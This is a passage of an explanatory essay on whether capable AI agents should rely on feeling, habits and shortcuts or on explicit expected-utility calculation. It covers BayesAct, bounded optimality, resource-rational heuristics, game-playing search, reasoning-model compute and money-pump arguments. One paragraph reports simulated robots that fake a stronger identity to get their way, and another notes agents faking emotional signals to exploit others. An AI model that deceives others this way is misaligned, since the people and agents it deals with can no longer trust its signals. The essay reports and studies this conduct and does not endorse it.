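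Hoey and MacKinnon conclude from this that agents in unpredictable surroundings will follow shared sentiments and cooperate, while agents in predictable ones will calculate and defect. But feelings can be uncertain too. If the impression of power had a standard deviation of 2.0, it would favour "doctor" by only about 1.2 to one, and "nurse" would fall from 70% to 67%. Loosening the link by raising γ to 2 has almost the same effect. Hoey and MacKinnon say that γ rises as a population becomes more diverse, because people then agree less about what a doctor or a nurse is like. An agent in an unfamiliar, mixed crowd is therefore least sure of the facts, but its sentiments are also least reliable there. Hoey and colleagues state explicitly in 2021 that vague sentiments push an agent back towards explicit reasoning, and that a mixed group with clear procedures may have precise facts and vague sentiments.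 So unpredictability favours feeling only when the sentiments stay clearer than the facts.

### A disappointing prize

The most detailed example concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. In a classic experiment associated with the psychologist Leon Festinger, teenage girls received one of two pop records that they valued about equally, and afterwards gave the one they received a higher rating. Hoey and MacKinnon simulate something similar with phones. Survey participants rated the iPhone 1.32 for goodness and the Blackberry −0.67, so the phones serve as a good prize and a bad one. The simulated person gets the Blackberry and starts with a probability of 0.8 that the prize is bad. The feeling in the model is the person's self-regard, with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 1.23. The link, with γ = 0.3, represents the expectation that good people have good things.

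The good prize is 0.68 away from the person's self-regard and the bad one is 2.67 away. The denominator in the exponential, 2(1.23² + 0.3²), is about 3.21. So the factor for "good" is exp(−0.68²/3.21) ≈ 0.87, and the factor for "bad" is exp(−2.67²/3.21) ≈ 0.11. Self-regard therefore counts as evidence of eight to one that the prize is good. The person started at four to one that it was bad, and ends at two to one that it is good. The probability of "bad" has fallen from 0.8 to one third. The published figure is 0.34. (The main text of both papers prints the bell curve without the 2 in its denominator, which would give 0.32. The 2021 appendix includes the 2.)

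The probability that the prize is bad falls further when the self-regard is more certain. It falls to about 0.0002 when the self-regard has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only to 0.64 when the standard deviation is 2.0.

This shortcut could be useful in a world where people who are well thought of also tend to have good things. If presents mostly come from people who know and like the recipient, then a popular child has some reason to expect a good one. But in the experiment the prize came from a stranger, and a girl's opinion of herself was unrelated to the quality of a record. Treating it as eight-to-one evidence is a mistake that can be expensive. Suppose a good phone is worth $100 more than a bad one, and a shop will swap the prize for a phone that is certainly good for $50. Somebody who thinks the prize is 80% likely to be bad expects to gain $30 by swapping. If the mistake lowers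 that probability to a third, they expect to lose about $17 by swapping, so they keep a prize that is probably bad.

A better reasoner would keep the 0.8 and make the swap. If it couldn't exchange the prize, it might decide to stop brooding over it, which is perhaps the real benefit of dissonance reduction in people. It could do that without changing its estimate of the phone.

The simulation also depends heavily on its figures for self-regard, which are survey ratings of the word "child", although Festinger's participants were teenagers. "Teenager" scores only 0.2 for goodness, with a standard deviation of 1.3. With those numbers in the same equation, the belief that the prize is bad rises slightly, from 0.8 to 0.82. With a self-regard of −2.0 and the original standard deviation, it rises to almost 0.99. Hoey and colleagues accept the general prediction, saying that a person who identifies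 strongly as a bad student should discount a good test result. They also say that a proper test would measure participants' actual feelings about themselves. This makes the model testable as psychology, but it is an unattractive design for a machine, because few people would want an assistant whose opinion of a phone or a test score depended on its opinion of itself.

Hoey and MacKinnon even note that people fall back on cognitive biases in unpredictable situations and therefore do worse than algorithms. A BayesAct agent relies most on feeling in these same situations.

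### Fairness and conformity

Two more simulations are attempts to reproduce findings about people. The psychologist Kees van den Bos (2001) ran a study in which someone else decided students' payoffs. Only half the students could voice an opinion about their payoff. Separately, he reminded half of all the students what being uncertain feels like. Those who could voice an opinion were less sad and disappointed than those who could not, and the difference was larger among the students he had reminded.

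The simulation represents the reminder by changing "student" to "anxious student". With no voice, the equations give a student an emotion of 1.5 on the goodness scale and an anxious student −0.84. The simulation represents having a voice as the action "compromise with", which raises the student by 0.44 to 1.94 and the anxious student by 3.15 to 2.31. The graph has the same general shape as van den Bos's, which is unsurprising because an anxious student starts much lower and has more room to rise. The calculation also uses only affect control theory, without the trade-off between facts and feelings that BayesAct adds. Hoey and colleagues suggest a better test, in which experimenters would vary uncertainty by degrees and look for a gradual change in emotion.

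The conformity simulation is odder. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant heard several people, all secretly working for Asch, give an obviously wrong answer to an easy question, and often went along with them. Hoey and MacKinnon's simulated participant starts with a 0.1 probability that its own answer is wrong and assumes that each of the others is right 85% of the time. The probability that it is wrong rises to 0.67 after five people disagree and 0.995 after ten. Hoey and MacKinnon explain this as a retreat from facts to feelings and group membership.

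But an agent with no feelings would conform faster. If people are right 85% of the time whichever answer is correct, each person who disagrees shifts the odds by 0.85 to 0.15, or nearly six to one. Five of them would raise an ordinary Bayesian's belief in the group's answer from 0.1 to 0.998. The simulated participant lags behind because its sentiment that students are good, and that good people give good answers, pulls the other way. The conformity comes from a reasonable trust in other people's eyesight and a failure to suspect that they are colluding. The simulation also fits Asch's results only loosely. He found that three or four people produced about as much conformity as a larger group, whereas the simulated belief is still rising between the fifth person and the tenth.

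Both simulations compare a model with human behaviour after the fact. Neither shows an artificial agent doing a task better because it has feelings, so someone could fully accept both as psychology and still agree with the practitioner about machines.

### From people to machines

For the step from people to machines, Hoey and MacKinnon rely on three short arguments.

The computational argument is that explicit models of other people become impossibly large. If each member of a group tries to model every type of person and every way they might behave, even ten types with ten behaviours give an astronomical number of combinations. Agents therefore need a simpler way to represent one another that still lets them cooperate. The argument depends on whether a capable machine would have to list the combinations.

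The evolutionary argument comes from the sociologist Jonathan Turner. He holds that early apes developed rough approximations to cope with life in the trees, and that their descendants on the savannah turned these into an emotional language that held larger groups together. Hoey and MacKinnon infer that a language that has lasted so long must be useful to groups, and would also be useful to groups that include machines. However, a trait can be useful to the animals that evolved it but unnecessary for something built differently.

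According to the social argument, groups that solve social dilemmas survive better than groups that don't, and solving them requires members to depart from individual rationality. Shared feelings, which agents synchronize through emotional signals, can make them do so. The argument doesn't establish whether anything else could work just as well.

A shorter conference paper from the same year, *Deliberative and Affective Reasoning* (Hoey, Sheikhbahaee and MacKinnon, 2019), repeats the passage about superintelligence and all three arguments. The 2021 journal version by Hoey and colleagues drops the passage and the conformity simulation, and presents the model as an account of human decisions. Hoey's later work is mostly about groups. *Equality and Freedom as Uncertainty in Groups* (Hoey, 2021) connects political freedom with how a group's members handle uncertainty, and *Social organization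 as the collective management of uncertainty* (Hoey, 2025) extends the idea to social structure in general. The claim about superintelligence therefore rests on a few paragraphs from 2019 and is much less developed than the model behind it.

### An alternative to decision theory, or a way of approximating it

The practitioner might reply that if BayesAct is what an agent with feelings looks like, then such an agent is an econ with some unusual beliefs. BayesAct is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard tool of decision theory for agents that can't see everything that matters. It keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and looks for the actions with the highest expected reward.

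Hoey and MacKinnon partly agree. They describe the connotative state as a *variational approximation* to the denotative one, meaning a simple probability distribution used in place of one too complicated to compute with. An agent needs the approximation because its resources are limited, and it is useful only while the agent can't compute with the full distribution. This puts their position close to bounded optimality, and they disagree with the practitioner mainly about how far away the limit is. They don't measure how good the approximation is. The ratings in the dictionary are averages of what survey participants felt, and nobody chose them to match the predictions of a fuller model.

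Asghar and Hoey show what can happen when BayesAct agents get more time to think. Two agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can either take $1 from a common pile or give the other $10 from it. Each starts out believing that both are probably friends, though either could be a scrooge. Their only reward is the money, with no bonus for keeping deflection low, and sentiment affects only which actions they consider. The agents sample actions that suit the identities they have in mind. For two friends, these include treating or toasting each other, which are much closer to collaborating than to abandoning.

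When the agents valued each future step 1% less than the one before, they always cooperated, however long they had to plan. When they valued each step 10% less, they still cooperated if they had under ten seconds to plan. With more time, one of them began to defect after a few games, and it started sooner the longer they had to plan. Asghar and Hoey explain that a short search never reaches the selfish option, so the agents cooperated partly because they hadn't considered the alternative.

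Asghar and Hoey found something similar with two simulated robots that earn a reward only by going to the same place, though each prefers a different one. By convention, the robot with the weaker and less active identity follows the other. When both had equal resources, the weaker robot got its own way by faking a stronger identity in 80 out of 1,000 games. When it had a better idea of who the other robot was, a wider choice of signals and up to 600 seconds to plan, it succeeded about 48% of the time in one version of the game. Feeling had been guiding the robot's search for a plan, but with enough computing power it searched beyond the actions that feeling favoured and used emotional signals to get its way.

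In these experiments sentiment does behave like an approximation, and it has less influence as computing power grows. In the dissonance example, however, the equation is solved exactly, so a faster machine would get the same answer. An agent with unlimited computing power and the same model of the world would still conclude that its Blackberry was probably good. The mistake about the phone comes from sentiment acting as an assumption about how the world works, that good people have good things. More computing can't correct that assumption unless the agent can also test it against evidence and revise it. Feeling therefore has two separate roles in BayesAct, and extra computing weakens only its role as an approximation.

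A defender can answer that the sentiments are valuable because people share them, just as a driver with unlimited computing power still does best to drive on the same side of the road as everybody else. But an econ would do that too, once it noticed which side other people use. In the same way, it could store the dictionary of ratings as facts about people, giving it a denotative model of connotative meaning. It could then predict that a patient will be upset with a doctor who harasses them, and act on the prediction. Hoey and MacKinnon concede that a purely rational agent could work out how to fake emotional signals and take advantage of BayesAct agents. They reply that emotions are very hard to fake, so others would sense small inconsistencies and shut the faker out. This is plausible for a human face, but they don't explain why it should hold for a machine, whose expressions are whatever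 its software produces.

Hoey has since made a stronger case for feeling as an alternative to calculation. Hoey argues that adding a term to everyone's utility function to reward the good of the group would not sustain cooperation, because each person would gain by quietly reducing the term's weight, and if everyone did so it would vanish. Social feeling avoids this problem, in Hoey's account, because it works before preferences come into play. For example, many people might prefer to go topless on a hot day, and nothing physically prevents them, but it never occurs to them as an option.

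Restricting the options an agent considers departs from the ideal agent, which considers every option. The restriction did not hold when Asghar and Hoey's agents had longer to plan. A designer who wanted it to hold as computing power increased would have to make it a fixed limit on what the machine may consider, and accept that the machine would sometimes miss the action its own utility function ranked highest.

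## The case for reasoning well within limits

Every real machine will sometimes miss its best action because its memory is finite and it must act before it has considered everything. The third position starts from this fact. Its supporters, mostly computer scientists and cognitive psychologists, keep expected utility as the measure of success but use it to judge the program a machine runs rather than each of the machine's choices.

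### The cost of thinking

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality, as the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian recount in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Type I is the classical kind, which treats thinking as free. Type II is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The puzzle about betting on a remote digit of π shows the difference. If a correct guess wins €10, a blind guess is worth €1 on average, because it is right one time in ten. Computing the digit raises this to €10. A type I agent always computes the digit, while a type II agent does so only if the computing costs less than €9.

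Deciding how much to think also takes thought. The decision is easy with π, but a chess player who wanted to analyse only the most useful lines of play would need to know in advance what each line would reveal. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) consider a plan with utility U, where C is the utility lost by evaluating it. A type II agent looks for the plan with the highest U − C. But U − C is just another utility function, so the agent faces a new problem of the same kind, usually a harder one, and solving it loses further utility that C leaves out. Subtracting that loss creates yet another problem, and so on forever. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that even single steps of this regress can be computationally hard, such as dividing limited thinking time among several possible actions.

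### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian escape the regress by giving the problem to the designer. For a machine M in an environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over all the programs that M can run, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in E. Omohundro's imagined designer applies the same standard.

Some program always meets this standard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't say which. No program can play perfectly rational tournament chess on such a machine. A program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but it would run out of time and lose long before then.

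V depends only on what happens in the world, not on how the program works, so a bounded-optimal machine might not count as rational on either the internal or the as-if reading.

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a simple kind of machine. It has a stock of decision rules, each with a running time and an average quality, and it runs some of them in order. When time runs out, it takes the action given by the best rule it has completed. They proved that if the machine knows its deadline, the best program runs only the best rule that finishes in time. A single rule is also best if every second of delay reduces the value of the action by a fixed amount.

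An unpredictable deadline can change this. Suppose a quick rule takes one second and gives an answer of quality 0.4, a slow rule takes five seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.8, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The quick rule alone has a 90% chance of finishing in time, so its expected quality is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The slow rule alone has a 50% chance, so its expected quality is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the machine runs the quick rule and then the slow one, it has a 50% chance of finishing only the quick rule and a 40% chance of finishing both. The expected quality is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52, which is higher than either rule achieves alone.

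They found a similar pattern in a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. It could use any of forty neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

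In the example with two rules, the quick rule matters less on a faster machine. At ten times the speed, the slow rule alone is worth 0.76 and the sequence 0.772, so the quick rule adds only 0.012 instead of 0.12. Another tenfold increase in speed cuts that to about 0.001. This calculation supports the practitioner, but it assumes that the slow rule stays the same. A designer could use the faster machine to run a better rule that again takes the full five seconds, which would make a quick fallback answer useful again. In noughts and crosses, more computing eventually stops improving the answer, but on a hospital ward there is probably no such limit. Whether extra computing makes shortcuts obsolete therefore depends on which kind of problem the machine faces.

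### Human shortcuts as good design

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. Their resource-rational heuristic is the one, among those a brain can carry out, that gives the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort.

Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved this problem for people, so a person facing a decision can use a simple rule without working out why it is a good one.

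The theory has made at least one successful prediction. In one type of experiment, people choose between several bets whose payoffs stay hidden until they click on them. Lieder and colleagues had a computer derive the best strategy for cases where the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the others. The best strategy was a shortcut that psychologists hadn't described before, in which people look only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome and take the first bet whose payoff is good enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this shortcut in the cases for which it was best. In related work on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time spent, although their strategy matched the best one only about 55% of the time.

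*Humans: Doing More With Less*, a talk by Griffiths (2019), gives an example that looks more like emotion. People tend to overestimate the chance of shark attacks and plane crashes. Griffiths asks how an agent should judge a risky action if it has time to imagine only a few outcomes. Imagining each outcome as often as it really happens works badly. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, an agent would have to imagine 38 games to be 99.9% sure of including a fatal one. It does better to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its utility, whether good or bad. If death is a thousand times as bad as surviving the game is good, 99.5% of the imagined games are then fatal, so imagining one or two is enough. The drawback is that rare disasters seem more common than they are. A program can compute this weighting by multiplication, though a person might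 experience it as fear.

This kind of explanation risks explaining too much. Ortega and colleagues point out that any behaviour is optimal for some objective, and Lieder and Griffiths tell researchers to revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes when a prediction fails. With enough adjustments, a researcher could make almost any bias look sensible. The shortcut for choosing bets is better evidence than the shark example because researchers derived it from the theory before anyone had looked for it in people. Lieder and Griffiths also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked about people who eat too much sugar and fat even though they know better, Griffiths replied that the theory isn't meant to explain every failing.

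### Habit and deliberation in one formula

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, offer a formula for how choices change as an agent gets more resources. The agent starts with habits, which give a probability p₀(x) of choosing each option x without any thought. Deliberation changes this to

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(βU(x)) / Z.

U(x) is the option's utility, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β measures the resources available for deliberation. At β = 0 the agent follows habit, and as β grows without limit the agent becomes a perfect maximiser.

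Suppose an agent would choose A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1 out of habit, but A has a utility of 0 and B has a utility of 1. At β = 3, A's weight stays at 0.9 and B's becomes 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.01, so the agent chooses B with probability 2.01/2.91 ≈ 0.69.

Ortega and colleagues show that an agent can follow the formula without calculating it. The agent draws an option at random from its habits and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. Here it always accepts B, and at β = 3 it accepts A about 5% of the time. This is a version of Simon's house seller, with a standard that becomes stricter as β rises. The number of draws gives β a concrete meaning:

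| β | Probability of choosing B | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 10.0 |

The formula is also the best policy for an agent that pays for departing from its habits. It maximises

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)),

which is expected utility minus the cost of processing information. At β = 3, always choosing B would bring a utility of 1 but cost 0.77, leaving 0.23. Following habit costs nothing and brings 0.10. The mixture in the table leaves 0.36, so an agent with these resources does best by choosing B only about two times in three.

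In this model, more resources do make an agent more rational. The two options are equally likely at β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and above that deliberation outweighs habit. But this threshold depends on how much better B is, and if B were better by only 0.01, it would be about 220. An agent that is almost perfectly rational about large differences may still follow habit when the differences are small. If habit gives an option zero probability, the agent never chooses it, however large β becomes. This is one way to represent Hoey's point that some actions never occur to people.

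Habit also affects how much work the agent must do. If habit gives B a probability of 0.1, a perfect maximiser needs ten draws on average to find it, and if the probability is one in a million, it needs a million. Good habits therefore still save a powerful agent work, even when they no longer affect its final choice.

These results depend on Ortega and Braun's assumptions that the resources needed to change what an agent knows depend only on probabilities, and that the resources needed for successive changes add up. These assumptions suit a search through a large, disorganised set of options, such as looking for a long straw in a heap. They suit an alphabetical list much less well, since a computer can find an entry there without drawing at random.

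### One decision system, two or more

In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) asked how many decision-making systems are best for a limited agent. Their agent has a fixed set of systems that do different amounts of computation, and it picks one for each problem. A larger set lets the agent match its effort to the problem more closely but makes choosing a system more demanding. They studied one-off choices between two alternatives and planning over several steps in an uncertain environment.

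The best number of systems depended on how much the problems varied and how much effort it took to choose between systems. When two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other was slow and accurate, as in dual-process models.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer nothing. A quick system takes no effort to run and solves every easy problem but only a fifth of the hard ones. A slow system solves every problem, but the effort of running it subtracts 0.3 each time. If 40% of problems are hard, the quick system alone averages 0.68 per problem and the slow one 0.70. An agent with both can use each where it is better and average 0.88, minus the effort of telling easy problems from hard ones. It should have both if that effort is below 0.18. If only 5% of problems are hard, adding the slow system gains at most 0.025, so the quick system alone may well be best. A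 third system of medium speed would be worth adding only if it saved more than it added to the effort of choosing between systems.

In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) found a plausible range of conditions in which the best pair of systems includes a fast one that does no deliberation. They also argue that the burden of choosing between systems remains even if an agent learns by trial and error which to use, because the agent takes longer to learn about more systems and makes mistakes meanwhile.

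Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, suggest a different reason for having a simple process alongside a complex one. They propose that the combination lets an agent describe its own behaviour more briefly, as a computer compresses a file, which helps it adapt. Their model reproduces findings on judgment, self-control and learning from rewards. This reason might still apply when computing power is plentiful, since simple rules often carry over to new situations better than elaborate ones that fit past experience closely.

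### Intuition and search in game programs

Programmers have built systems of this kind. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced a method called Expert Iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. A neural network suggests moves immediately. A slower search uses these suggestions to decide where to look ahead, and usually finds better moves. The network then learns to imitate the search, and its improved suggestions make the next search better. The program started with only the rules and eventually beat MoHex, an earlier champion Hex program.

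In the same year DeepMind used a similar loop in AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. Its network alone rated 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength, and 5,185 when combined with search. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, also learned chess. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while the chess program Stockfish examined about 60 million, but AlphaZero won 155 games of a 1,000-game match and lost six. Stockfish's programmers added a neural network in 2020.

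AlphaZero's search also behaves much like Ortega and Braun's formula. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) showed that the search approximately maximises expected value minus a penalty for departing from the network's suggestions, and that the penalty shrinks as the search goes on. The network's suggestions correspond to the habit in the formula, and searching longer corresponds to raising β.

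These systems are old, and they played games with fixed rules and a clear winner, but they show that habit can be useful even to a machine that plays far better than any human. AlphaZero improved with more time to search, but it would have wasted that time without a network to guide its search.

### How long a language model should think

The same trade-off now arises in language models, under much messier conditions. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps take more computing. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024, and reported that its accuracy on competition mathematics rose as it spent longer thinking. But users don't want to wait a minute for the answer to a simple question, such as what the capital of France is.

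AI companies have tried different ways of setting how much a model reasons. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model that could answer quickly or reason at length, and let users limit the reasoning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, a router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, which is close to the pair of systems that Milli and colleagues describe. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can itself adjust how much it reasons to suit each question.

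*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to train this judgment directly. The researchers scored each piece of reasoning by its *value of computation*, the expected gain from doing it minus a penalty for the computation it uses. They had a model produce many chains of reasoning, kept the ones with the best scores, trained the model on them and repeated the process. The resulting models wrote 20% to 37% less text than models using standard methods, with about the same accuracy.

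Stopping early can improve answers as well as save time. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models did worse when they reasoned for longer. Some were trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits somebody has if they have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probabilities or computer code added. Claude models became more distracted by these additions as they reasoned for longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. They relied sensibly on hours of study when they reasoned briefly, but longer reasoning led them to give more weight to features that predicted grades less well. Showing them some real examples largely fixed this.

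Ortega and Braun's formula can't produce such a result as it stands, because it assumes that deliberation gets the utilities right, in which case a higher β never lowers expected utility. But suppose A is the better option in the earlier example, and the agent's reasoning mistakenly favours B. The agent then chooses B 23% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 6. A good habit protects an agent from its own bad arguments, and better reasoning reduces the need for that protection, while a faster processor does not.

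Gema and colleagues chose tasks that would bring out the problem, and the same models benefit from more thinking on many hard problems in mathematics and programming. But other researchers have found similar effects on ordinary tests. In *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly prompted models to keep thinking. Accuracy first rose and then fell, while the answers varied more from one attempt to the next. Later that year, in *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues tested 33 models on a mixture of easy and hard questions and found none that managed its effort well on both. Reasoning models wrote hundreds of words about trivial questions without improving their answers, and large models that didn't reason often did worse than much smaller ones that did. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these particular failures may not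 last. But developers are still working on how long a model should think, as one would expect if deciding when to stop is itself a hard problem.

### Room for calculation and for feeling

Much of Omohundro's case still holds. With more computing power, a well-designed limited agent makes choices closer to the ideal. But it won't necessarily end up doing everything by explicit calculation. As long as its problems are too large to search completely, it does better with good habits than without them, and it may also need them as a check on its reasoning.

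Hoey and MacKinnon can use the same point, since shared sentiments could be among those habits. Sentiment worked roughly like a habit in Asghar and Hoey's agents, and such agents will depart further from it when they have longer to plan, as Ortega and Braun's formula suggests.

None of this work, however, gives a reason to prefer emotional shortcuts to other kinds. The mail sorter's quick networks, the shortcut for choosing bets and AlphaZero's suggested moves all work without emotion. AlphaZero does have something a little like the first of Osgood's dimensions, since its network rates a whole position with one number for how good it is for the player. But that number is a forecast of who will win, and training corrects it when it is wrong, whereas BayesAct's ratings come from surveys of feeling. To show that a machine needs those ratings, somebody would have to compare them with a learned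 summary of the same size that predicted how people behave.

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, counts emotions among the internal drives, along with hunger, curiosity and the mating urge, and considers such drives critical to any generally intelligent agent. He says an agent couldn't succeed in a complex and dangerous world without curiosity and a sense of self-preservation, and that even a robot waiter would need to motivate itself. But Minai defines general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on one's own behalf, which builds motivation into the definition. His list of drives also comes from animals, and a robot waiter has no use for some of them. It would need some reason to explore and some way to avoid damage, but a designer could provide both with ordinary terms in a utility function.

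Limits can even produce some of the social behaviour that Hoey and MacKinnon attribute to feeling. If two unlimited, self-interested players know how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma they will play, the only stable outcome is for both to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by the mathematician Abraham Neyman showing that nearly full cooperation can also be stable if the players are simple machines whose memory isn't too large for the number of rounds. Such players could sustain cooperation without any feelings about each other, though the theorem doesn't show that they would settle on it.

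## Whether avoiding exploitation forces an agent to maximise expected utility

An agent that relies on habits and shortcuts will sometimes make inconsistent choices, which others may be able to exploit for profit. This is the basis of a well-known argument that capable machines will end up acting like expected-utility maximisers, however they start out.

Elliott Thornley (2023) sets out the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* in order to attack it. A strategy is *dominated* if some alternative would leave the agent better off in a way it cares about and no worse off in any other. The first premise is that any agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices fit some utility function. The second is that sufficiently advanced machines won't pursue dominated strategies. It follows that the choices of such machines will fit a utility function. This conclusion is only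 that the machines will choose as if they were maximising utility, and it doesn't cover how they work inside.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In 1944 John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
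- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, and will keep Y when Z is likely enough.

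An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value the agent always maximises. The proof constructs this function by assigning a number to each outcome. Suppose the best outcome is a bicycle, with utility 1, and the worst is nothing, with utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between a pair of shoes and a 40% chance of the bicycle, the shoes have a utility of 0.4. Continuity guarantees that such a percentage exists. Independence implies that the agent is also indifferent to replacing the shoes with that gamble inside any larger lottery. A 50% chance of the shoes therefore has an expected utility of 0.2, so the agent prefers a 30% chance of the bicycle, which has an expected utility of 0.3.

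The theorem itself is not about losing money. Philosophers connect the two with *money-pump* arguments, which try to show that an agent that breaks an axiom can make a series of trades that guarantees a loss.

### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent has an opera ticket and $100. It prefers the theatre to the opera, the cinema to the theatre and the opera to the cinema, and it will pay $1 for each swap to a ticket it prefers. A dealer swaps its opera ticket for a theatre ticket, then for a cinema ticket, and then for an opera ticket, charging $1 each time. The agent now has the ticket it started with and $97. If the trades continue in this order, after 99 of them it has an opera ticket and $1.

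This agent doesn't look ahead. Suppose instead that it knows the dealer will make only these three offers and will leave as soon as it refuses one. It can see that if it holds the cinema ticket, it will pay to get the opera ticket back and end up $3 poorer, so it would refuse the second offer. Knowing this, it accepts the first and goes to the theatre, having paid $1. It prefers that to what it had at the start, so the pump has failed.

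Foresight doesn't fully protect an agent with cyclic preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps contains arguments that apply even to agents who know every offer in advance. And if the dealer offers all three tickets at once, the agent has no best choice, because for each ticket there is another it prefers. Cyclic preferences are therefore a defect that a capable machine would have reason to repair even if nobody tried to exploit it.

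### An egg and a wedding album

Thornley's objection concerns completeness. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. The agent might be indifferent, as most people are between two equal pots of ten-dollar bills. In that case, adding a dollar to either option would make the agent prefer it. But the agent might still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second attitude a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent it, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the extra dollar would make the agent prefer the egg, and if they had different utilities, the agent would already prefer one.

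A dealer can try to exploit the gap. The dealer first offers to swap the agent's egg for the album. The agent has no preference against this, so it may accept. The dealer then offers to give the egg back in exchange for the album and a $1 fee. The agent may accept this too, since a dollar isn't enough to make it prefer keeping the album. It would then have its egg back and be a dollar poorer.

The agent's preferences allow these trades but don't require them. Thornley proposes a rule that would prevent the loss, which is that the agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent gave up the egg when it took the album, so it refuses to pay a fee for the egg. Following this rule makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness. The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive,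 it knows what offers are coming, and it can work out how it will respond.

The rule needs some changes for an agent that can be surprised. If an unforeseen flood destroys the album and the dealer then offers the egg for $1, the agent can only pay for the egg or have nothing. Both are worse than the free egg it once turned down, so the rule forbids both. But the agent's loss is bad luck, and complete preferences wouldn't have prevented the flood.

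Completeness matters because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume it. Thornley finds the same gap in other results that people cite as coherence theorems. Dutch book arguments, for example, show that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't restrict its preferences. Omohundro, who used the threat of exploitation in his argument about self-improving machines, overlooked completeness.

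Philosophers have defended incomplete preferences in people as well. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality doesn't require completeness. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, uses a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to show that someone who can't compare the two can still choose rationally over time.

### Gains that nobody claims

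John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with incomplete preferences, even if they avoid losses, still pursue dominated strategies because they pass up gains. We can picture such an agent as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto. The agent prefers one option to another only if no subagent objects.

Suppose a planning system has two members, one that values housing and one that values parks, with no exchange rate between the two goods. Either member can veto a proposal. Tomorrow the system will receive one of two proposals, with equal probability. The first adds 3 units of housing and removes 1 unit of parks, and the second does the reverse. Whichever proposal arrives, the member it harms will veto it, and the system will gain nothing. If the members agreed beforehand to accept either proposal, each could expect to gain ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) =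 1 unit of the good it values. They therefore have a reason to agree, and once they do, the system behaves as if it had an exchange rate.

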